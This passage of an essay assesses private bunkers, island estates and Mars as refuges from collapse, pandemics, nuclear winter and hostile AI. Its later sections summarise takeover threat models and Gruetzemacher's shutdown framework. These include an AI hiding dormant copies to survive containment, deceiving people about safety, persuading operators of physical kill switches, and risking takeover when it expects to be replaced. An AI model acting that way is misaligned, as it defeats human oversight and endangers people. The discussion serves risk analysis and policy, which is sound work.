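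Hall said the silo had two generators that could each run the building for two and a half years, or five years in total. At 55 kilowatts, five years of power comes to 2.4 million kilowatt-hours. A diesel generator produces about 3.5 kilowatt-hours per litre, so the silo would need nearly 700,000 litres of fuel, or about 23 road tankers' worth. The company's specifications list a generator but no quantity of fuel. Diesel also deteriorates in storage, often within a year or two unless somebody treats and filters it. Each generator would have to run for 22,000 hours, about as long as it would take to drive a car a million kilometres, and the occupants would have to change the oil and filters dozens of times.

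Nearly all the electricity ends up as heat, and each person gives off another 100 watts. The total is about 62 kilowatts, as much as 40 small electric heaters. The silo has 45 geothermal wells, each 300 feet deep, to exchange heat with the ground. Each metre of well would have to handle only about 15 watts, which is a light load, so overheating should not be a problem while the pumps work. A power failure would stop most of the heat, but it would also stop the fans and the water pumps.

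How long the medicine lasts depends on what each person needs. The silo has a small medical and surgical centre. At ordinary rates, 75 people have about a one-in-three chance of at least one case of appendicitis in five years, and if their average age is in the mid-fifties, two or three of them will die in that time. Many tablets stay usable for years after their expiry date, but unopened insulin needs refrigeration and usually has a shelf life of two or three years, so someone with type 1 diabetes could die before the food ran out.

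Spare parts are the hardest need to plan for because nobody knows which part will fail. Suppose a refuge depends on ten kinds of machine, such as pumps and fans, and that each machine has a 10% chance (an invented figure) of breaking beyond repair each year. A single machine then has a 59% chance of lasting five years. With one backup of each kind, the refuge has an 83% chance of still having a working pump after five years, but only a 16% chance of still having a working machine of every kind. A second backup of each kind raises the 16% to 49%. A machine shop and a good mechanic would improve these odds, but contaminated fuel or a flood could ruin a machine and both its backups at once.

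The table puts the needs together for a full silo.

| Need | For 75 people over five years | What the silo has | When it runs short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air | Constant ventilation | Three filters | About 11 days if sealed; otherwise when fans or filters fail |
| Water | 550,000 gallons | 75,000 gallons stored, plus treatment | 250 days without pumps |
| Food | 375 person-years | About 180 person-years | 2.4 years |
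| Power | 2.4 million kilowatt-hours | Two generators, batteries, a turbine | Five years at best, if the fuel is there |
| Heat removal | 62 kilowatts | 45 wells | When the pumps stop |
| Medicine | Varies by person | Small surgical centre | Two or three years for insulin |
| Spare parts | Unpredictable | Stock and a machine shop | When something irreplaceable breaks |

If the intakes stay open and the machines keep running, food runs out first, after about two and a half years. With only 36 people, food would last the full five years, and the stay would probably end when fuel ran out or a machine broke. Power matters most in either case, because air and water depend on it.

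Few private bunkers are this well equipped. Hall says that he spent $20 million on the silo, or about $270,000 for each of 75 people. The shelter company Vivos is converting 575 old munitions stores at xPoint, a site in South Dakota. Garrett found that residents there had paid $25,000 to $35,000 for an empty concrete shell. It comes without filters, generators or food, and unless the owner buys them, it provides only physical shelter.

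### What happened inside Biosphere 2

Hall described his silo to Garrett as "a completely closed system" and compared it to Biosphere 2, a sealed glass building in Arizona where eight people tried to live for two years without outside air, water or food. Unlike Biosphere 2, the silo takes in outside air, and what happened in Biosphere 2 suggests that this is an advantage.

The crew went in on 26 September 1991. They had a farm, a small rainforest and 200,000 cubic metres of air, about 14 times as much as the silo. The building leaked less than 10% of its air a year, according to its engineer (Dempster, 2008, *Tightly closed ecological systems reveal atmospheric subtleties*). Over about 16 months, oxygen fell from the normal 20.9% of the air to 14.4%, which is like living at an altitude of 4,000 metres. Crew members became exhausted and had trouble breathing in their sleep. In January 1993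 the managers pumped in oxygen.

Oxygen fell because microbes in the rich soil used it up and gave off carbon dioxide faster than the plants could reverse the process, which nobody had planned for. Bare concrete inside the building then absorbed much of the carbon dioxide and formed calcium carbonate, locking the oxygen into the walls. Dempster calculates that a leak of 1% of the air per day would have hidden the decline. For a private owner, a slightly draughty bunker with good filters is therefore safer than an airtight one, unless the outside air is too poisonous for filters to clean.

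The farm supplied 83% of the crew's diet in the first mission. The crew were hungry for much of the time, lost an average of 16% of their body weight, and began eating stored seed in late 1992. Most of the pollinating insects died, while ants and cockroaches multiplied. The farm had over 300 square metres per person in the Arizona sun, far more space and light than the silo's two floors of indoor gardens could provide.

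Biosphere 2 was designed to run on outside power. External generators supplied an average of 700 kilowatts for eight people, according to *Supplementing Closed Ecological Life Support Systems with In-Situ Resources on the Moon*, and Dempster explains that pipes from an external energy centre carried the heating and cooling. A private refuge that recycled everything in this way would need about 90 kilowatts per person, whereas the silo uses less than one.

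Within the first year, the crew had split into two factions, and former close friends were barely speaking. They disagreed about whether to put research or strict isolation first, and the project's managers and scientific advisers were having the same argument outside. Psychological tests did not find the depression that Jebari mentions among the crew, and one member, the doctor Roy Walford, later insisted that the factions had cooperated fully in running the building. They had good reasons to cooperate, since they knew when they would leave and anyone in danger could go to hospital, as one member did for an injured finger. Occupants of a private refuge after a collapse would have no known date for leaving and no hospital to go to.

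A second crew, of seven people, entered Biosphere 2 in March 1994. They grew all their own food and needed no extra oxygen, which suggests that the first mission's technical mistakes were fixable. The second mission ended after six months, during a fight over the project's management.

Chinese researchers have since kept small crews in better-controlled systems. In a 180-day test, oxygen and carbon dioxide stayed at safe levels, but the crew's daily intake fell from about 2,600 kilocalories to 2,000 by the fifth month, according to *Multi-System Adaptation to Confinement During the 180-Day Controlled Ecological Life Support System*. A later experiment in Beijing lasted 370 days, but two groups of four took turns, so nobody stayed longer than 200 days at a stretch (*Microbiomes of air dust collected during the ground-based closed bioregenerative life support*). Both experiments improved on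 Biosphere 2, but both took place with a working city just outside.

Hall has tried to learn from the human problems. He hired a consultant who had worked on Biosphere 2, planned to rotate jobs so that everyone would learn how the critical systems work, and limited residents to three days' groceries at a time so that they would meet while shopping. These ideas are sensible but untested. In a 1959 government experiment in California, 99 prisoners spent two weeks underground and came out in good health and spirits, but two weeks is less than 1% of the stay Hall is selling.

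### A remote estate in a country that still works

A farm in a functioning country avoids most of these difficulties. Its occupants can breathe outside air, grow food in sunlight, and get water and basic power from a well and some solar panels. More importantly, they can drive to a hospital or order a new pump, whereas medicine and spare parts are the two needs a bunker handles worst. Such a farm can last indefinitely, but it would protect people less well than a bunker against fallout or an armed crowd, and it would become much less useful if the country around it stopped functioning.

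Some islands could last much longer than others without outside supplies. Rushkoff points out that small ones depend on ships and planes for basic goods, and that solar panels and water filters need regular servicing. Hawaii imports well over 80% of its food. Zuckerberg's 2,300-acre ranch on Kauai could feed his family and staff, but most of the island's 70,000 or so other residents would run short of food within weeks if the ships stopped.

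New Zealand has more than enough food but no oil refinery. Boyd and Wilson, two New Zealand public health researchers, write that without shipping the country would lack diesel and other refined fuels, all of which it imports, as well as valves, lubricating oil, tyre rubber, many chemicals and electronics. Trucks carry almost all the food, and only 1.2% of vehicles were electric when Boyd and Wilson wrote in 2022. Foreign experts often fly in to repair essential machinery. Boyd and Wilson think the country could gradually regress to something like 18th-century farming as fuel ran low and irreplaceable parts wore out.

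Boyd and Wilson were arguing against the philosopher Toby Ord, who had written that it was hard to see why New Zealand would not get through a nuclear winter with most of its technology and institutions intact. They accept that people there would probably have enough to eat, but disagree that technology would survive without trade. Their argument is stronger than Ord's for any collapse that lasts years, since tractors need diesel and tyres. But the slide to 18th-century conditions they describe is a scenario rather than a forecast, because New Zealand gets most of its electricity from hydroelectric dams and people who are short of parts find substitutes.

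Fuel became a practical worry in 2026, when war in the Middle East disrupted oil shipments. New Zealand refurbished two storage tanks at Marsden Point, the site of its former refinery, and the first diesel arrived by July, according to Xinhua's *New Zealand activates strategic diesel reserve amid supply risks* (2026). The reserve holds about 90 million litres, roughly nine days of national use. The New Zealand Government's *Diesel reserve extended to maintain fuel security* (2026) reports that the arrangement was extended in October to August 2027. Fuel companies must also keep 21 days' worth of diesel in the country, according to Scott3's *2026 Fuel Prices & Security of Supply*, though this is a forum post and therefore a weak source.

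If the reserve comes on top of that minimum, the country has about 30 days of diesel at normal rates. Limiting use to a fifth of normal, and reserving it for farms, food trucks and emergency services, would stretch the supply to 150 days. That would outlast most shipping crises but would not reach a second harvest. Boyd and Wilson knew of no plan for rationing in such a catastrophe when the University of Otago announced their study. An owner could bury a private tank, but the estate would still depend on neighbours and power stations without one.

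The review *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, August 2026) compared countries using 152 documents about nuclear war, volcanic eruptions, cyberattacks, pandemics and other global disasters, and found no place resilient to all of them. Australia did best. New Zealand also came up often, but with many weaknesses. For a long loss of infrastructure, the review favours Australia and New Zealand, if they can keep trading, and Switzerland and Uruguay, which have plenty of hydroelectric power. Argentina, where Thiel has bought a house, scores well on food and badly on inequality and political stability.

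The rankings are less reliable than they look, because they are based partly on how often other writers mention a country, and Boyd both co-wrote the review and supplied some of its evidence. The reasoning about cyberattacks is more useful to a refuge owner. Older electricity grids can be easier to defend because staff can run them by hand, as Ukrainian engineers did after Russian attacks disabled their digital controls. Farms that use little fertiliser or pesticide would keep more of their output. A rich, highly automated country may therefore be a worse place to wait out an AI-assisted cyberattack than a somewhat old-fashioned one, though its wealth would help with nearly everything else.

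### If the crisis led to nuclear war

An AI-related crisis could turn into a war between nuclear powers, for example if one government mistook a cyberattack on its early-warning systems for the start of a nuclear strike. The refuge would then have to outlast a nuclear winter. Burning cities would send smoke into the stratosphere, above the rain that would normally wash it out. *Public health and nuclear winter* explains that the smoke would spread around the world and block sunlight for several years, cooling the surface and damaging harvests.

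Boyd and Wilson used crop models to estimate how much food island countries would still produce after a nuclear war. They measured each war by the soot it sent up, in teragrams (millions of tonnes), and assumed that people need at least 2,200 kilocalories a day to avoid losing weight. Only five of the 38 island nations stayed above that level after the largest war. The journal version of their study revised some of these early figures but not the main conclusions.

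| Country | Normal output (kcal per person per day) | After 27 teragrams | After 150 teragrams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 12,938 | 11,463 | 9,483 |
| New Zealand | 9,569 | 7,837 | 4,000 |
| Iceland | 11,660 | 6,868 | 3,486 |
| Vanuatu | 3,280 | 3,153 | 3,146 |
| Solomon Islands | 3,385 | 2,935 | 2,939 |

In the same models, American food production falls by 59% after 27 teragrams of soot and by 99% after 150. If 75 people in the Kansas silo ran out of food after 2.4 years, they might come out to find the fields above still too cold to farm.

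The worst case is disputed. Boyd and Wilson mention a dissenting estimate that a war between the United States and Russia would produce 30 teragrams of soot, with a likely range of 14 to 66. At that level New Zealand would have a large food surplus, and even American farms would still produce some food. Location within a country matters too. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* reports that New Zealand could cool by up to 5 °C and lose between 8% and 61% of its crops. With 3 °C of cooling, wheat in Canterbury would ripen about 40 days late, and grain in colder Southland might not ripen at all.

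Wilson told The Irish Times (*Australia and New Zealand 'best placed to survive nuclear apocalypse'*, 2023) that he worried about "a false security for New Zealand", because its farms rely on imported diesel, pesticides and machinery. Australia has more energy and industry, but its military alliance with the United States makes it a more likely target. An owner choosing between them has to weigh Australia's higher risk of attack against the greater chance of running out of parts in New Zealand. Either country is much safer than a bunker in the northern hemisphere, provided the owner arrives before flights stop.

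### Who got out during COVID-19

The pandemic was the only recent large test of exit plans. Most people who left home did not go far. Mobile phone data suggested that about 420,000 people, or 5% of the population, left New York City between March and May 2020, and that the richest neighbourhoods lost 40% or more of their residents. Many went to second homes within a few hours' drive. The entertainment billionaire David Geffen isolated on his yacht in the Grenadines, and Google co-founder Larry Page spent part of the pandemic in Fiji. Rushkoff notes reports that private island agents had more enquiries than they could handle.

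Some Americans flew to New Zealand in the first weeks of March. Bloomberg reported that one Silicon Valley executive had to phone Rising S, a Texas shelter company, to ask how to open the door of his bunker there. The story came from Rising S, which had an interest in telling it.

On 19 March 2020 New Zealand closed its border to nearly everyone except citizens, residents and their close families. Owning a house there did not give a foreigner the right to enter. The government exempted some workers, including film crews. Altman had told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that his backup plan for a pandemic was to fly with Thiel to Thiel's house in New Zealand. Thiel could have gone because he is a citizen, but Altman has never reported having citizenship or residence there, and without either he would have needed an exemption.

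Page applied for New Zealand residence as an investor in November 2020, but officials could not process the application while he was abroad. In January 2021 his child fell ill in Fiji, and New Zealand let them both in for emergency hospital treatment. Officials approved his residence about three weeks later. Money helped, since few families could have paid for the flight or the visa, but he got in because of a medical emergency that anyone might have had.

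From April 2020, people arriving in New Zealand had to spend two weeks in guarded hotels, and there were too few rooms. By late 2021 the government was allocating rooms by lottery, and even some citizens spent months trying to get home. A New Zealand passport guaranteed entry, but not by a particular date, which would be a serious weakness in a disaster that unfolded faster than the pandemic.

People who did get into New Zealand were well protected, mainly by the country's policy. According to Jehn and colleagues, places that kept the virus out or eliminated it had 2.1 fewer deaths than normal per 100,000 people in 2020 and 2021, while other places had 166.5 more. The policy protected renters in Auckland as much as estate owners at Wānaka. Survival Condo advertised on its website that its filters could screen out the virus, but by mid-2020 none of the owners was living in the silo. Perhaps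 they thought the danger was too mild to justify living underground, or they had more pleasant places to go.

Baum and Adams studied two very different pandemic refuges, China and Western Australia. China is an authoritarian country with long, populated land borders, while Western Australia is a democratic state separated from the rest of Australia by desert. According to a summary from GCRI, Baum's research institute, both had centralised governments, the ability to isolate themselves and strong motivation to keep the virus out during the first two years of the pandemic. Residents lived fairly normally for much of that time.

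Both refuges were temporary, and the time a refuge gains is valuable only if people use it to prepare for reopening. While the paper was under review, the more contagious Omicron variant reached China, and Western Australia decided to open its borders. Western Australia had vaccinated nearly all its adults by then, and its death rate stayed fairly low. When China dropped its restrictions in December 2022, many of its oldest people had not had enough vaccine doses, and estimates of the deaths that followed exceed a million.

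### What an engineered pathogen would change

Keeping infected people out works against any disease that spreads between humans, whether it is natural or was designed in a laboratory using AI. Turchin and Green note that quarantines kept American Samoa and New Caledonia free of deaths from the 1918 influenza pandemic. *The prioritization of island nations as refuges from extreme pandemics* (Boyd and Wilson, 2020) ranks Australia, New Zealand and Iceland as the best candidates, but leaves open how quickly each could close its border after the disease was detected elsewhere.

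An island refuge's chance of keeping out a pandemic could depend on how quickly it closed its border. Before the pandemic, about 20,000 people a day arrived in New Zealand. If one traveller in 100,000 carried a new pathogen, the country would have an 82% chance of keeping it out by closing the border within a day, and a 37% chance if closure took five days. A pathogen that spread for weeks without symptoms would probably arrive before anyone knew to look for it. An attacker could also release it in several countries at once, including those where people planned to take refuge.

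A small bunker has an advantage because so few people enter it. Even if one person in 1,000 were already infected, a group of 75 would have a 93% chance of containing no carrier. Its filters could then keep out germs from outside, the danger Henry's tent in California was designed for. If one of the 75 did carry the disease, the filters would not help, because everybody would breathe the same indoor air. The group would need to keep new arrivals in separate rooms with their own ventilation for longer than the incubation period. Turchin and Green make a similar point about island airstrips, which let evacuees arrive quickly and bring the infection with them.

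COVID-19 is a poor guide to how the rest of the economy would fare in a deadlier outbreak. It killed fewer than one in 100 of the people it infected, so power station staff, lorry drivers and pharmacists kept working. If a disease killed a third of the people it infected, many of these workers would reasonably stay at home. Jehn and colleagues list such a pandemic as a possible cause of infrastructure collapse. A country that kept the disease out would still have its workers, but it might lose its imports, and New Zealand would again have to rely on its diesel stocks.

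Vaccines allowed the COVID-19 refuges to reopen safely. Britain authorised one in December 2020, less than 11 months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. People in a full silo with food for 2.4 years could wait that long, and so could Henry, who planned for three years. But the vaccine came from laboratories and factories whose staff kept going to work while the virus spread in their countries. If a worse disease shut down those laboratories and factories, people in bunkers would have to wait for the germs to die out, and some can persist in animals or soil for decades.

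## Could anyone hide from a hostile AI?

At a conference in October 2023, Joanna Stern of *The Wall Street Journal* asked Sam Altman on stage whether he was concerned enough about AI to have a bunker ready. Business Insider reported that he said he had "structures" but wouldn't call them a bunker, and added, "None of this is gonna help if AGI goes wrong." He also called the question ridiculous. He answered quickly and didn't explain his reasoning, but he had no obvious reason to play down his own preparations. Earlier that year he had endorsed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

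Other people have made the argument that Altman left out. The pseudonymous forum writer A. Nobody points out that a billionaire in a bunker can wait for an asteroid's dust to settle or for a pandemic to pass, but that an AI takeover might leave no habitable world outside. In outline, the argument has three premises:

1. A hostile AI could find a refuge and get in.
2. If it did not bother to, it could outlast the people inside.
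3. Even a refuge that never ran out of supplies would fail if the AI changed the air, climate or sunlight around it.

The AI could defeat a refuge by doing any one of these things. But the argument also assumes that nobody stops the AI first, and that its goals give it a reason to do at least one of them.

### Finding, outlasting and overheating a refuge

A hostile AI could easily find most of the known refuges. Reporters learned about Zuckerberg's shelter from planning documents, and Survival Condo advertises its silo. Even a secret bunker leaves traces, because builders remember it and fuel suppliers keep invoices. An AI with access to most of the world's records could probably piece these together. A hut built by hand in a forest would be much harder to find, and the AI might have no reason to look for it. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, an explainer from the education project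 AISafety.info, reports this as a common view among forecasters, who note that many people already live in remote, harsh places and would pose no threat.

Whether an AI could outlast the people in a refuge depends on what the AI needs to keep running. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) argues that an advanced AI would need data centres, networks, robots, factories and power supplies to operate worldwide. People still run and repair most of these. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of differing opinions about AI risk, records one optimist's argument that if civilisation collapsed, an AI that depended on human infrastructure would fail, while some humans would survive.

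This argument is more reassuring for humanity than for a bunker owner. Power stations that burn fuel would soon stop without staff, but some solar farms could run unattended for years. If a tenth of the computers connected to such a farm failed each year (an invented rate), half would still be working after six and a half years. The food in the Kansas silo would last 75 people about 2.4 years. An AI running on failing computers might therefore outlast the food in a full bunker, though not a village that grew its own. An AI that could plan ahead would also have a reason to delay harming the people it relied on until robots could do the maintenance.

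Some critics of the extinction argument expect people to intervene during that waiting period. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the case that humanity would pass several "checkpoints" at which it could intervene, such as before automating the whole economy or giving an AI control of weapons. They doubt that people could still intervene successfully after building a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds humans in virtually every field, because it could probably earn money and persuade people to help it. This is a good reason to act early, but a weaker reason to expect later interventions to fail if the AI is only somewhat better than people, or good at some things and bad at others.

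Ordinary industrial growth could change the environment, though this sounds like the most far-fetched of the three. *Why They Disagree* also records an objection that the Earth lacks the energy and materials for a runaway AI, but the point about energy is weak. People use about 20 terawatts, while the Earth absorbs roughly 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. Suppose an AI's industry started with as much energy as people use today, doubled that every year, and got the energy from nuclear fusion or from satellites that beamed it down. Its waste heat would equal the absorbed sunlight in less than 13 years, and the average surface temperature would approach 70 °C.

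The doubling rate is invented, and because computers work badly in heat, an AI might move its industry into space long before then. But a bunker could not protect anyone from such heat for long. The Kansas silo stays cool by passing its heat into the ground, which works only while the ground is cooler than the rooms.

### Three kinds of hostile AI

How much a refuge could protect its owner depends on how much power the AI gains and whether killing people is its aim or a side effect.

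| Case | What a refuge does | What the owner comes back to |
|---|---|---|
| People eventually stop an AI of limited reach | Can prevent death | A poorer country with a human government, perhaps with its networks still off |
| An AI indifferent to people takes over land, energy and industry | Delays death, or makes no difference because the AI spares people anyway | A world the AI controls, which may be too hot or dark to live in |
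| An AI sets out to leave no survivors | Delays death while the AI's reach is incomplete | Nobody |

### If people stop the AI

When people can still regain control, their countermeasures may endanger a refuge owner as much as the AI does. Gruetzemacher describes three levels of response. The mildest isolates a single data centre. More serious incidents would justify cutting networks and shutting down whole regions of cloud computing. As a last resort, governments would switch off electricity and factories over wide areas, which would probably harm billions of people by disrupting medicine, food and water. Gruetzemacher would reserve this for an AI that was about to take power from humanity permanently.

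A refuge with its own well, food and power could save its owner's life in such a shutdown, just as it could in any other infrastructure collapse. It could also help if the AI had caused the damage itself. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, warns that failed takeover attempts could kill many people. It adds that if there were many rogue AIs, it would be more likely that one of them would benefit from something like a pandemic, against which good air filters would be useful.

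The owner might have to wait a long time, because containing an AI does not eliminate it. Gruetzemacher warns that a contained system could leave dormant copies and start up again once the restrictions ended. The surest remedy would be to keep the networks off until people had replaced the equipment. An owner who had planned for a month's blackout might find that the power returned but the internet did not, leaving them without card payments, deliveries and most of a technology fortune. Still, the owner would be alive in a country run by people, which is the best result a refuge can offer against a hostile AI.

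### If the AI takes over and is indifferent to people

The best-known case that an AI would kill everyone is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their thesis, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), is that people who build a superhuman AI will by default lose control of it.

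An AI would not need to hate people to destroy them. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares gives several reasons why a truly indifferent AI would do so. It could use the energy in plants and animals. If it enclosed the Sun to collect the light, the Earth would freeze. And people who had built one superintelligence might build a rival to it, so removing them might be easier than watching them.

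A common objection is that the solar system is big enough for everyone. According to an opinion article in Live Science, AI would prefer space because computers do best in a cold vacuum and the Earth is wet. Soares replies that an indifferent AI could use both the Earth and the rest of the solar system.

Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky (2024) compares an AI letting that light through to the French billionaire Bernard Arnault giving up $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault does not send strangers $77 just because he can afford it, and Yudkowsky argues that an AI would not spare Earth just because the loss would be small.

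The same number can support the opposite conclusion. In a comment on Soares's essay, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano estimated that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone, and that keeping the Earth habitable would delay its expansion by about a month. A very faint preference for keeping people alive would be enough to outweigh so small a gain and so short a delay. Christiano noted that a trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and that most societies would spend far more on goals they barely care about. He still thought a takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions, mainly because AIs fighting each other might grab resources in a hurry, and weaker AIs might find people hard to control.

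Christiano is right that even a weak motive could lead an AI to spare people if doing so took few of its resources but, as Yudkowsky says, the AI would still need a motive. They mainly disagree about whether an AI's goals would give people any weight at all. In *Resources for Chapter 5*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI is unlikely to care about people "even a small amount". Redwood Research guesses there is a 70% chance that an AI that had taken over would have a motive to spare people strong enough to stop industrial growth from killing most of them. A reader who commented on the *Notes* put the chance of an AI caring even a little at no more than 10 to 15%.

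No experiment can settle this safely. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) notes that nobody should test the extinction hypothesis directly unless they are already confident it is false, and that even indirect tests usually require building powerful AI. Critics have used this as an argument against Yudkowsky and Soares. One critique, on the reading list for 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, is titled *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. But a theory that is hard to test could still be true, and the optimists' estimates are equally untested.

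Redwood Research's numbers give a rough upper limit on how much a refuge could improve someone's chance of surviving an AI takeover. They imply a 25% chance that a takeover kills everyone. In the other 75% of outcomes, about 35% of people die, so the average person's chance of survival is 0.75 × 0.65, or about 49%. A perfect refuge that prevented every death short of extinction would raise this to 75%.

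A real refuge would add far less, because many of those deaths would come from changes to the whole planet. The *Notes* mention that an AI with a slight wish to keep people alive might boil the oceans and house humans in a shelter. But the AI would own that shelter and decide who lived there, so a billionaire with property deeds and guards would have no better chance of a place than someone who had never prepared.

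If the AI gave no weight to human lives, a refuge might delay death by some years. The forum post *How to survive in an AGI cataclysm* recommends a good boat, or a home in a region with few metal ores, because an AI looking for raw materials would probably start elsewhere. That is reasonable advice for the early years of an industrial takeover, but it would stop working once the AI's industry darkened the sky or heated the oceans.

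Owners who survived might not regain much of their old lives. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes extinction from permanent disempowerment, in which people lose all meaningful influence over the future even if they remain alive and prosperous. An owner could come out to find plenty of food and a comfortable house but never again run a company, choose a government or change anything the AI did not want changed.

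### If the AI sets out to leave no survivors

Killing everyone would be difficult even for an AI that aimed to do it. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, describes how a team of three investigated whether an AI could succeed. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They then examined nuclear war, disease and climate change.

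In the team's analysis, nuclear war would not kill everyone, even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in existence. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The team thought it plausible that an AI could kill nearly everybody by using several engineered diseases together. The main obstacle to killing the rest would be communities that isolated themselves when they heard about the outbreaks. Carbon dioxide would not warm the planet enough to kill everyone, but some industrial greenhouse gases are so powerful that they could leave nowhere on Earth habitable.

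The team concluded that extinction would be very hard for an AI to cause, but not impossible. The AI would fail unless it had extinction as a goal, controlled the necessary weapons or factories, could win people's help and hide its plans, and could keep running after society collapsed.

This is the most encouraging analysis for refuge owners, because it treats isolated groups as a real obstacle. But it is better evidence against a quick extinction than against a slow one. A conqueror can take control without killing most of the population. In May 1940 the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered the day after an air raid on Rotterdam that killed about 1,150 people. An AI that had gained control in a similar way could spend decades looking for the remaining refuges. Vermeer's last requirement allows for this, since an AI able to run without people would not need to hurry.

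RAND's team also considered only three dangers, all familiar, and a superintelligence might find others. Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on this possibility. In *Resources for Part II* they write that the extinction story in their book "isn't a prediction", and that the outcome is easier to foresee than the route because many routes lead to it. Similarly, a beginner who plays chess against a grandmaster can be sure of losing without knowing how. But the comparison assumes that the AI is as far ahead of everyone else put together as the grandmaster is of the beginner, and that it can act on the physical world as freely as a player moves pieces. Sienicki and Sienicki reasonably argue that a case for extinction has to show why intervention, survival and adaptation would each fail.

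The people most likely to own bunkers might also be the people a hostile AI had most reason to find. Soares's argument about rivals applies most strongly to those who know how to build another superintelligence or can pay for one. *How to survive in an AGI cataclysm* advises its readers to be as harmless to AIs as possible. A commenter objected that people kill a lot of ants even though they threaten nobody. Even so, a fisherman on a remote island would probably outlive an AI company founder whose bunker had been reported in the newspapers.

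### The case for a few months underground

The best argument for a private refuge is that the period just before or after AGI arrives could be violent but short. In response to Ilya Sutskever's proposal for a company bunker, Zvi Mowshowitz, who publishes a weekly review of AI news, thought that a bunker would do "absolutely no good" against the AGI itself but might help with other threats, especially in a "brief early window". A reader replied that Sutskever had understood this very well and had wanted the bunker only for the turmoil of the transition.

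Such a period could be dangerous even if no AI took over for good. Governments might fight over the technology. A weak AI might attempt a takeover and fail, and officials might cut the power to stop it. Each could be deadly for a few months and then fade, as radioactive fallout does.

If an ordinary person had a 10% chance of dying in the transition and a refuge halved that risk, its owner's chance of getting through would rise from 90% to 95%. If there were then a 60% chance that the world was still liveable, the owner's overall chance of survival would rise from 54% to 57%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate that a refuge is worth most to people who are optimistic about the world afterwards. For someone who puts the chance of a liveable world at 10%, the same refuge adds only half a percentage point.

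The owner would also have to judge when to go in and when to come out. Judging when to go in is as hard as judging when to flee abroad. If the AI is good at deception, the owner would have less reason to trust a message that it is safe to leave than they would after a hurricane.

### Locks and pumps that run on software

The locks, cameras, pumps, air filters and batteries in a modern luxury refuge may all have software controllers, and some manufacturers can monitor or update these over the internet. This lets an engineer in another country notice a failing pump before anyone on the estate does, but it also means that someone who has never visited the refuge can affect whether the doors open and the air circulates. A hostile AI that gained control of a manufacturer's systems could do the same, and thick walls would not prevent it.

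The equipment might fail even if the AI did not target the refuge. A filter controller that has to contact its manufacturer every month could stop working when the manufacturer's computers went down, and so could a robot guard. It is also unclear who would repair the air filters if AI had brought down the economy.

Simpler equipment would be safer. A hand pump has no software to update, and a door with an ordinary key needs no password. Owners can also keep paper manuals and choose machines that work offline. Gruetzemacher recommends the same principle for public infrastructure, with physical shutdown controls at power stations that nobody can bypass through a computer, and robots with hardware that requires regular permission from human-controlled systems.

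However, disconnecting everything would leave people in a refuge with no news and no way to call a doctor, and they would not know when to leave. A simple radio receiver would help, but an AI that controlled the stations could broadcast whatever it liked, so someone might eventually have to walk to the nearest town to check whether it was safe.

### Making a shutdown survivable

Gruetzemacher's paper is mostly about what governments should do, and it treats resilience as a way to reduce both the risk and the damage. Some resilience measures would make it harder for an AI to escape human control. The idea, which draws on earlier RAND research, is that people do not have to outsmart a superintelligence if they can base safeguards on physical and mathematical limits that it cannot get around. If a power station has a disconnecting switch that only a person can operate, an AI has to persuade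 that person, and it might fail or give itself away.

The rest of the work would help people survive the shutdown. Gruetzemacher gives priority to food, medicines and backup power, and argues that leaders are more likely to order a shutdown in time if they expect the public to live through it. Let p be the chance that the AI will take over if nobody acts, D the share of people who would die in a takeover, and C the share who would die in the shutdown. If the shutdown is sure to work and leaders want to minimise deaths, they should order it when

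p × D > C

Redwood Research estimates D at 50%. If a shutdown would kill 10% of the population (an invented figure), leaders should wait until the chance of a takeover is above 20%. If stored food and backup power cut the deaths to 1%, they could act at 2%, when the evidence was still weak and the AI had spread less widely. A private refuge for 75 people hardly changes C, so it barely makes an early shutdown easier.

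Gruetzemacher also thinks that credible plans could deter an AI from attempting a takeover by making it less sure of success. This is more speculative, because it assumes that the AI calculates its chances and believes the threat. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that an AI that expected its makers to replace it soon might take the risk anyway.

The framework leaves out how anyone would detect a loss of control or confirm that an alarm was real, and those steps could take up most of the time available. Nobody has tried a shutdown on this scale, and an AI running in several countries could survive one ordered by only one government.

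## Would Mars be a backup?

A bunker or a New Zealand farm shares the Earth's air, sunlight and climate, so its owner cannot escape a disaster that changes the whole planet, but people on Mars might. Elon Musk has argued for years that a single catastrophe can wipe out a species living on one planet, and that a second, self-sustaining home would let it survive. SpaceX made the same case in the prospectus for its 2026 share sale, writing, "We do not want humans to have the same fate as dinosaurs" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

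In 2018 Musk put the chance that he would move to Mars at 70%, but he rejected the idea that it would be an "escape hatch for rich people". According to Fortune (2018), he said settlers would work nonstop to build the base, might die there and might be unable to return. Axios' *Elon Musk* quotes him as saying the chance of dying is "much higher" on Mars than on Earth. He is surely right about the early years, so anybody who mainly wants a long life would do better to stay on Earth. But a settlement could preserve humanity even if all its founders died young, provided they left healthy children and the means to support them.

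### What Hassabis told Musk

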